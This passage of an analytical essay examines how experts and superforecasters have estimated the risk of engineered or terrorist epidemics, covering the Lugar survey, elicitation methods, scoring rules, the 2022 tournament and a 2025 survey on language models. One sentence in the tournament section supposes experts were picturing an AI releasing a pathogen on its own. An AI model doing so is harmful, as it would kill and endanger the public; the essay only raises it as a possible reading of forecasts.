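Defenders of the warnings can argue that the attacks didn't happen because governments took notice, but this defence is weak for both the Graham–Talent commission's forecast and the Lugar survey. The commission said an attack was more likely than not unless the world acted decisively. In January 2010 it gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly enough to prevent mass casualties from a biological attack, which suggests that the world had not acted decisively. If so, the forecast should be judged as a plain "more likely than not". The defence is weaker still for the Lugar survey, which had no such condition. Its respondents should already have allowed for the prevention they expected, so only unexpectedly good prevention would excuse them.

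The public record doesn't support a second reply, that there were near misses. A plot that failed at the last moment would be stronger evidence than a year in which nobody tried, but all the known biological attacks since 2011 used toxins, so none came close to starting an epidemic. The Metaculus questions on thefts and samples, which covered the early steps that near misses would have involved, also resolved "No". Secret plots may exist, but they can't be used as evidence for a public forecast until someone reveals them.

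The world might also have been lucky. The median Lugar respondent's estimate implied an 80% chance of a decade without an attack, so luck isn't needed to explain why none occurred. If the probability of an attack was 97%, as some respondents said, the chance of such a decade was only about 1 in 33.

The most persuasive defence of Lugar's figure of 2% a year is that it was never a forecast of a catastrophe. An attack that killed 50 people might have met his criterion of "numerous fatalities", so critics are wrong to treat the figure as a failed prediction of a pandemic. But attacks that kill at least 50 people should happen more often than attacks that kill at least 100,000, so 20 years without a major biological attack is stronger evidence against a forecast that used the lower threshold.

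### Do threat assessments reward alarm?

Sceptics think incentives and self-selection pushed the estimates up. In a companion appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued in 2005 that experts become more prominent and better funded when the risk is greater. He added that politicians who commission such surveys usually want to raise awareness, and alarming results do that best. Booker and colleagues also quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argued that the people who become national security experts are the ones who worry about national security. Pinker argues that the public sees pessimists as serious and optimists as complacent.

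The Lugar survey fits this account quite well. Lugar had co-written the main US programme for securing Soviet weapons and wanted more spending on such work. Among his respondents, 79% said their country spent too little on non-proliferation, and none said it spent too much. A former aide told Booker and colleagues that the report emphasised the percentages because they would attract the press.

Other writers then left out the caveats. Lugar had stressed that his survey was not "a scientific poll", but Booker and colleagues found 119 documents citing it, of which only 14 criticised its methods or results. One news headline presented the combined figure for all weapons as a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act". Twenty years later, Righetti still describes the survey as one in which experts estimated a 50% likelihood of an attack within five years.

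Incentives can't be the whole explanation. Lugar promised not to attribute individual answers, so nobody could win fame by giving a high one. The Metaculus forecasters had no budgets to defend, yet they gave a 32% chance of an engineered-virus attack in under four years, well above the Lugar experts' 20% for any major biological attack within ten years. Perhaps some scenarios seem more likely because they are vivid, as Pinker has argued. The sceptics' evidence also has a selection effect, because a forecaster who said "2%" in 2005 made no headlines and doesn't appear in lists of failed predictions.

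### What carries over to present forecasts

The older record gives some reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of an attack within a few years. It gives almost no reason to choose between the 2025 survey's two figures, 0.3% and 1.5% a year, and it doesn't show how much to lower either one. The 0.3% is about a seventh of the Lugar median, but it refers to a far deadlier event and includes accidents, so we can't tell whether forecasters have become more sober. Some current forecasts still resemble the old ones. In October 2025 the community forecast on Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019) was 25%, or roughly 7% a year for the time remaining.

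Forecasts that include accidents can also be hard to settle, as Rees and Pinker found. If a new virus killed 100,000 people in 2028, scientists might still disagree about its origin years later, and the survey's question might have no agreed answer.

Current warnings differ most from earlier ones on how much skill an attacker would need. In 2008 terrorists needed to recruit a willing scientist, and the worry now is that an AI system could do part of that scientist's job. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) cites recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses, and argues for building defences before anyone demonstrates an effective weapon. But experts produced those viruses, so the work is better evidence of what AI can design than of what a novice could make.

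Earlier forecasters also believed that technology had changed the odds. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. He may have been right about the number, since Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus without help from advanced AI. If so, a major reason there has been no catastrophic attack is that hardly any of those people wanted to carry one out, and AI that teaches laboratory skills would not change what they want. If Righetti's figure is much too high, lack of skill may have prevented such an attack, and AI could help people overcome that barrier.

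## How people are asked for very small probabilities when their reasons may be dangerous

Researchers can't use past attacks or expired forecasts to distinguish a risk of 0.3% a year from one of 1.5%, so most current estimates depend on asking people what they think. But people are bad at judging very small probabilities, and the experts who know most about biology may be unable to explain their answers without helping an attacker.

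### Estimating twice

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) write in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that experts' estimates often come from informal and largely untested procedures. An obvious one is to put the experts in a room and ask them to agree on a number. Everyone else may then stay close to the first number they hear, and junior members may not want to contradict a famous professor. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, replaces the meeting with anonymous questionnaires. Each expert answers alone, a facilitator circulates the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again, often for several rounds.

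The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) descends from Delphi, and its experts talk to each other but don't have to agree. People have used it in biosecurity and intelligence analysis, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adopts it for the risks of AI. Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, explain the steps for doctors who study rare diseases and so also have little data.

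Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the range contains the true value. Working alone stops one person's mistake from spreading before the group has heard the full range of views. Asking for the extremes first makes it harder to settle on one number and add a token margin on each side.

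The experts then compare and discuss their answers. This should let them share knowledge, such as a study that only one of them has read, and show where they have interpreted the question differently. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the organisers kept scores anonymous throughout and sought agreement only on the meaning of terms, to avoid peer pressure. A second private estimate lets people hold out against the majority, or change their minds without having to admit it.

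The last step is to combine the second estimates into one number. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes behavioural aggregation, in which the group does this itself, from mathematical aggregation, which uses a formula. IDEA uses a formula, and the choice of formula matters a great deal for small probabilities. Suppose five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is 2.3%, and the fifth expert's answer accounts for 88% of it. The average is the right choice if each of the five is equally likely to have the true figure. The median is better if the fifth expert uses "10%" to mean "unlikely". The headline figures in the 2025 survey are medians, so a few very worried experts would hardly affect them.

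No formula can correct for a badly chosen panel. Jiang and colleagues cite research showing that publication records and years of experience predict accuracy poorly. They also warn that volunteers may hold stronger opinions than people who decline, and recommend recording why people decline.

### Why one in a thousand is hard to judge

Jiang and colleagues advise asking about familiar quantities, such as how many of 20 patients would have a certain outcome. A doctor may well have treated 20 such patients, but nobody has observed how many epidemics occur in 1,000 years of modern biotechnology.

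People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. Morris (2023) calls this the "Heisenberg effect" of forecasting in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. A questionnaire about engineered epidemics can hardly avoid this effect, because it has to ask about them.

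The format of the answer also matters. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a risk less alarming as a percentage ("5%") than as a frequency ("1 in 20"). Frequencies avoid awkward decimals below 1%, but some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because the denominator is larger. Rounding also distorts small probabilities more than large ones. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has to turn 0.3% into either zero or 1%, which is more than three times as high.

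The institute found a far larger effect when it surveyed several hundred members of the public alongside its 2022 tournament. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described the experiment in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Respondents first gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities, but no new information about AI, and asked again. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, and the median for any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

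The lower figures aren't necessarily better. When the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that the risk was very small, in which case their answer depended on the list. But the original 2% is just as suspect, because people may also use it to mean "very small". Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

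At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be a factor of 600, far larger than the fivefold difference between 0.3% and 1.5%.

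Researchers can look for better question formats by testing them on risks with known answers. Karger tried this with Rodriguez, who first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on such questions. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether the pattern would last.

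Morris also proposed testing whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves on tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. In a reply to the post, Stan Pinsent suggested asking people first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a number. A format that works for questions about lightning could still fail for engineered epidemics, which have no comparable base rate.

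### Why scores give so little feedback

Forecasters normally improve by finding out how well they did. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

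Nobody can avoid the first term, and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. Honest answers therefore do best on average, but the penalty almost disappears for rare events. The table assumes a true probability of 1 in 1,000.

| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event happens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.001000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.000999 |
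| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.001080 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.003400 |

If the true risk is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% worsens their expected Brier score by 0.000081, and one who calls the event impossible worsens it by 0.000001. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens it by 0.01, over 120 times as much as the tenfold overstatement. If a tournament deducted $100 times the score from each forecaster's prize, saying 1% instead of 0.1% would cost about one cent in a year without an event.

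If the event happens, the forecaster who said 1% scores better than the one who said 0.1%, even though 0.1% was right. The forecaster who said 0.1% would need 181 equally unlikely events not to happen to make up the difference. A logarithmic score discourages people from saying zero, because the penalty is unlimited if the event then happens. But it doesn't make a year without an event more informative.

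Prediction markets can also give poor estimates of very small probabilities. In October 2026, after a technician at a Siberian laboratory reportedly died of plague, Alexander (2026) compared several forecasts in *Top Forecasters On The Plague*. Sentinel, a team of superforecasters, gave a 0.7% chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months, and two AI forecasting systems gave 1% and 0.2%. A market put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a plague pandemic at 5%. Alexander dismissed this figure, calling markets "notoriously bad" at very small probabilities. One likely reason is that a trader who thinks the price is too high must tie up about 95 cents to win 5.

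### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Some questions, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, can't be scored in the forecasters' lifetimes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person for how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its median is to forecast the outcome as accurately as possible. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the method for existential risks, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly if at all.

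Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another, the reciprocal group, for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still beat the control group. These results are encouraging, but the questions were about ordinary quantities, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method works for 1-in-1,000 risks.

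Forecasters might also coordinate on something other than the truth. If three people win a prize only if they give the same answer, they can all say zero and skip the research. Karger and colleagues argue that this strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one participant always makes an honest effort. They assume that people who make the effort expect to reach the same answer, which is doubtful for engineered epidemics.

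A shared bias is harder to remove. Suppose a forecaster believes that a risk is 0.1% but expects the other team's median to be 1%, because people exaggerate small probabilities. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about the truth with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*, so the best answer is

(*α* × 0.1% + *π* × 1%)/(*α* + *π*).

With equal weights this is 0.55%, and a forecaster who cares only about the prize should say 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect forecasters with strong records to be biased. But a strong record on ordinary questions is poor evidence of accuracy at 1 in 1,000, where a tenfold error barely changes the score.

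The weakness that matters most for biosecurity is that a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't help with classified facts, which the other team has no chance of discovering.

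### When an explanation could help an attacker

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue that researchers should consider how much a piece of information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. A probability is rarely hazardous by itself, but an expert who justifies it by explaining why an attack is easier than people think may also reveal how to carry one out.

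The result of Righetti's model depends on epidemic potential, meaning how likely a released agent is to start a growing outbreak and how many people that outbreak would kill. To fully defend an estimate of epidemic potential, an author would have to compare agents and explain why some would spread better than others, and an attacker could use that comparison to choose one. It is much safer to explain an estimate of how many people have the necessary training.

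Researchers can reduce the danger by wording the question vaguely. The main question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey specified a death toll but not a pathogen or method. Respondents can answer such a question without writing down anything sensitive, but they may be imagining quite different events. If they can't describe those events to each other, discussion won't reveal the misunderstanding.

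Another option is to publish a model's inputs but withhold the arguments for them. Readers can then redo the arithmetic with other values. If the model multiplies its steps together, a threefold error in one input causes a threefold error in the total, so a sceptic can see how much the total depends on the missing argument, but not whether that argument is correct. Even a number published without its argument has some value. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is easier to prove wrong than one that it will rise "significantly".

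A closed panel lets experts share their reasons with each other but not with the public, so it preserves the discussion stage of IDEA. If the evidence is classified, everyone on the panel needs a security clearance. This would exclude many academic biologists and superforecasters, and leave mostly people who work for governments or their contractors.

### What outsiders lose

Without an explanation, readers could easily have mistaken FutureSearch's 1% plague forecast for the risk from the Siberian laboratory. The AI system noted that the worst recent year had 79 recorded plague deaths. When Alexander questioned it further, it attributed most of the 1% to the possibility of an unusually bad year for Madagascar's regular epidemics, and said the chance of a pandemic from the laboratory was "effectively zero".

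Outsiders who don't know the reasons also can't tell how many independent pieces of evidence support an estimate. Suppose the public evidence implies a risk of 0.2%, and a classified report would raise the odds fivefold, to about 1%. Three experts read the report and each say 1%. An outsider who mistakes this for three separate discoveries would multiply the odds by five three times and arrive at 20%. Taking the median doesn't solve the problem, because the median of a five-person panel would rise from 0.2% to 1% when a third member read the report, even though the evidence was the same.

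Published numbers can also be counted twice. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the 2022 tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard", while accepting that they may be wrong. This is reasonable if nothing better exists, but the study's annual rates are based on those forecasts and so are not an independent estimate of the risk. Karger used this study as an example when he suggested that people who put the tournament's numbers into a model should add some uncertainty, because the answers may depend on how the institute asked the questions.

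Forecasters who can't see the private evidence tend to anchor on published estimates. Karger described unproductive tournament exchanges in which an expert relied on a figure from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster objected that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. If a rationale were secret, forecasters would be in the same position, able to accept or reject the number but not to discuss the reasons for it.

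Defenders of secrecy can reply that publishing too much is worse than publishing too little. An estimate that nobody can check might lead to several years of wasted money, but nobody can take back a dangerous method once it is public. Authors may not know which detail an attacker is missing, and few readers could check the technical reasons anyway.

Openness matters most when the people producing an estimate benefit from a particular answer. Sceptics of the Lugar survey worried about incentives to exaggerate, but a company that wants to release a model may prefer a low number. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that AI companies often rely on proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. They tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biological risk but found the available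 evidence too limited. Some forecasting research is private too. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute mentioned completed private research on AI and cybersecurity, some of which the institute planned to publish.

Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately for each input whether to publish the reasons behind the estimate. The reasons for an estimate of how many people attempt attacks are mostly historical and usually safe to publish. For epidemic potential, independent reviewers with access to the evidence could report whether it supports the estimate, how much the experts disagreed, and how many of them relied on the same source. Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would be much less likely to count one secret report as three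 separate pieces of evidence.

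## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. The institute had to deal with both tiny probabilities and explanations that could be dangerous. Clancy's *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023) takes its annual rates for a "time of perils" from the participants' answers.

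### How it worked

The institute recruited superforecasters with help from Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. It found experts by advertising and by writing to university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that about 500 people applied, and that research assistants decided who counted as an expert and in which field. Only 14 of the 80 experts specialised in biological risk. Williams reports that they included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor.

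Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team saw what other teams had written. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

The institute set aside money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For the long-range questions, it used a form of reciprocal scoring, paying participants for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would forecast. It also gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. The published forecasts are mainly the participants' own beliefs, which the institute did not reward on the long-range questions.

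In the main tournament, participants debated whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity and gave written reasons for their forecasts. The institute kept questions about deadlier biological events out of the debate because it feared that the reasons might be information hazards. Participants answered those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without explaining their answers. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and 7 experts completed the second, which provided the final forecasts for a global catastrophe and for extinction.

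### The biological forecasts

The table gives the final medians from Clancy and Williams. The deaths in the first eight rows must occur within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survivors.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% | 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
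| Natural pathogen kills over 1% | 2030 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% | 2050 | 1.69% | 5% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% | 2100 | 3.62% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

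"Natural" here means only that nobody had genetically engineered the pathogen, so an unmodified virus that leaked from a laboratory would count. An engineered pathogen could also escape by accident, so neither category covers terrorism alone.

For engineered pathogens, the experts' median forecast for 2100 is 2.6 times the superforecasters' at the 1% threshold, 3.75 times at the 10% threshold and 100 times for extinction. Dividing each median by the one before it gives a rough idea of where the groups disagree. The superforecasters' medians imply that about one in five engineered pandemics that pass the 1% threshold would also pass the 10% threshold, and that one in 80 of those would end in extinction. The experts' medians imply proportions of about three in ten and one in three. The groups therefore roughly agree about how often a pandemic that passes the 1% threshold would also pass the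 10% threshold, but disagree enormously about how often one that passes the 10% threshold would end in extinction. These proportions are approximate, because a ratio of medians need not match what any individual believes and the 1% threshold belonged to a different part of the exercise.

Even a disease that killed 99.99% of today's population would not count as extinction, because it would leave about 800,000 people, 160 times the tournament's threshold of 5,000.

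The groups also differ on how the risk changes over time. The experts' answers imply an annual risk of about 0.35% between 2030 and 2050 for an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity, and about 0.05% after that. The superforecasters' answers imply about 0.06% and 0.05% for the same periods. Clancy notes that we would expect the risk to fall if science eventually brings the danger under control, although the forecasts don't show how much of the fall the forecasters credited to science. He also warns that most of these changes over time are small compared with the spread of opinion.

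Forecasters also estimated how many attacks would kill at least 100,000 people by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 0.038 attacks by non-state actors, or about 0.14% a year, and 0.15 attacks by states. The experts' median was zero for both, which is hard to reconcile with the 8% chance they gave that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 80 million people by the same date.

Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific pathways, or that experts were thinking of something the questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. Accidents could account for some of the difference, since the experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes killing over 1,000 people by 2050 (the superforecasters expected 0.68). Forecasters may also have entered the most likely number of attacks, in which case someone who thought an attack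 had a 5% chance of happening might have entered "zero". Most of the biological questions were also optional, so different experts may have answered them. A reader could cite the same small panel as very worried about engineered pandemics or as expecting no large attacks.

The experts expected two attacks by non-state actors to reach a threshold of 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters expected one. Both groups were predicting attacks far deadlier than any biological attack a terrorist or criminal has carried out.

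### The arguments

Each team wrote a shared summary of its reasoning, including arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Williams draws on these summaries, which don't show whether each argument came from experts or superforecasters.

Most teams thought technology would make it easier to synthesise or modify pathogens, so more people could do it. They disagreed about how hard it would be to make a virus that was both deadly enough and contagious enough, and about whether anyone who had one would manage to use it successfully. A forecaster can accept that the science is getting easier and still give a low forecast because they doubt that anyone would use such a virus successfully.

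Many forecasters doubted that anyone would want a biological weapon, because such weapons are difficult and expensive to develop, can't be aimed, and have never worked well. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a deterrent, and that a group that wished to kill everyone wouldn't care about aim. Poor strategic value seems a strong reason for governments and groups with political goals to avoid biological weapons, but it doesn't rule out attackers who want to kill everyone. Despite this argument, the median superforecaster expected that seven countries would be thought to have bioweapons programmes by 2050, and the median expert expected 10.5.

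Forecasters who went below the historical rate for natural pandemics cited vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health, and most expected technology to provide more ways of fighting disease. One team added that many of the worst epidemics in history struck populations that had never been exposed to the disease, which is less likely now that people travel so much. Arguments for a higher forecast were that travel spreads new diseases faster, populations are ageing, and changes in climate and land use may bring more pathogens into contact with people. The reasons for optimism apply less well to engineered pathogens, because several forecasters thought that creating a dangerous one would be easier than defending against it.

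Teams disagreed about which past events to count when estimating base rates. Some wanted to include attempted or suspected attacks, but most counted only events that would have met the question's criteria, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions.

The surveys didn't ask for arguments about the step from catastrophe to extinction, so there are none to report. This precaution was reasonable, but it leaves outsiders least able to judge the largest disagreement in the biological results.

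### Why so few people changed their minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023), the original report on the tournament, reported "minimal convergence of beliefs". The groups moved apart on extinction from engineered pathogens, as the superforecasters' median fell by about a factor of ten between the two surveys while the experts' rose slightly. The same was true among people who answered both surveys, so dropout doesn't explain the divergence.

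The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts converged most clearly on AI. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this convergence to persuasion, since news during the tournament could have had the same effect.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the stalemate is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed rather than weighing evidence impartially. This is easier to do when forecasts can't be proven wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. However, this evidence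 covers only the more worried side of the debate about AI.

Participants who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* had more practical complaints. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, waited what felt like more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by then. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose notes were often hasty. Another participant doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls.

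Better conversations might not have narrowed the disagreement much. The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger thought they understood each other well by the end, but their forecasts barely changed. The worried group put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

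An underlying difference in outlook could explain both results. Participants who gave a high probability to one danger tended to give high probabilities to all the others, even largely unrelated ones. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, supervolcano or similar natural event would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy interprets the pattern as a bias, and thinks it more likely that pessimists become experts on catastrophe than that optimists win forecasting tournaments. Karger thinks it could equally reflect a coherent belief about how well the world copes with shocks. Such a belief could affect forecasters' estimates of how many people an eruption would kill, but not their estimates of how often volcanoes erupt.

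### Which group to believe

Clancy puts about a 75% probability on the superforecasters being right rather than the experts. He cites the correlated pessimism and the contest in predicting other people's answers. The 20% of superforecasters who did best in that contest put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the 20% who did worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Perhaps those who understood the other side best were less alarmed. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an extreme view will misjudge the typical answer, whether or not the view is correct.

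He also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, for which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 attacks and the lower ends to 1.23. Only one attack apparently took place. If attacks are independent, one attack is about twice as likely with an expected total of 1.23 as with 2.75, so this is mild evidence that the experts were too pessimistic.

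The XPT's participants may not represent experts or superforecasters well. A comment on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report as saying that 42% of all the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, who are often concerned about existential risk. The institute expects that its biorisk experts were more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference would be. According to another comment, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Selection could also have made the expert group less worried, because the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to join. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, which would leave the remaining superforecasters slightly too worried. With seven experts, the median is also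 just one person's forecast, the fourth-highest. The net effect of selection is unknown.

### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public.

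Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

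| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress in both fields but were closer to the truth in only one, so their success there does not show that they understand technology better or that we should trust their biological forecasts.

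Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risk by 2100. Karger had expected something like this, because people who disagreed about extinction had given similar short-term forecasts.

The next questions resolve in 2030, but they will barely help show which group forecast engineered pandemics better. If no engineered pathogen has killed 1% of humanity by then, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.01, since they gave this outcome a 99.75% chance and the experts gave it 98.78%. If none has done so by 2050, the factor would be 1.07.

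The forecasters' underestimates of AI progress make their biological forecasts look dated. If AI makes an attack easier, those who expected slow progress probably gave estimates that were too low given how fast AI advanced, though nobody can say by how much. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and none of its 14 biological questions covered help from AI.

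## The 2025 survey on language models and human-caused epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's next major study of biological risk was entirely about help from AI. TIME reports that the institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It published the results in July 2025, with Williams and Righetti as the first two of 13 authors.

The institute looked for experts among the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Of the 46 who took part, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone, and 78% had a doctorate. This is a much stronger panel than the tournament's 14 biorisk experts. It may still lean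 towards concern, since people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably worry about the subject more than the typical microbiologist does. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical tournaments, but that is little evidence of how well they understand virology.

The threshold for the 2028 epidemic was 100,000 deaths, but more than $1 trillion in damage would also count, according to the blog post *AI and Biological Risk*. The answers therefore aren't purely forecasts of deaths.

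### From a test result to a risk

The survey was designed to link the risk of a human-caused epidemic, which nobody can measure directly, to the results of LLM tests that a company can run in a few weeks. Respondents estimated a baseline risk and the risk in each of 13 scenarios in which LLMs had achieved some result in the first quarter of 2026. If an AI system later achieves one of those results, policymakers will already have a risk estimate made before anyone had a stake in the answer.

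The baseline and the conditional forecasts constrain each other. Let *E* be the epidemic and *T* the test result. Then

P(*E*) = P(*T*) × P(*E* | *T*) + P(not *T*) × P(*E* | not *T*),

where P(*E* | *T*) means the probability of *E* given *T*. The median expert's forecast rose from the baseline of 0.3% to 1.5% if LLMs matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Suppose one person gave both answers and thought there was a 10% chance of LLMs doing this by early 2026. Their probability of an epidemic if LLMs fell short would have to be about 0.17%. If they thought the chance was 20%, it would have to be zero, and anything above 20% would contradict their other answers.

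A fivefold increase therefore makes sense only for someone who would be surprised by the test result. Most of the experts would have been surprised, because they expected LLMs to reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040.

### The capability scenarios

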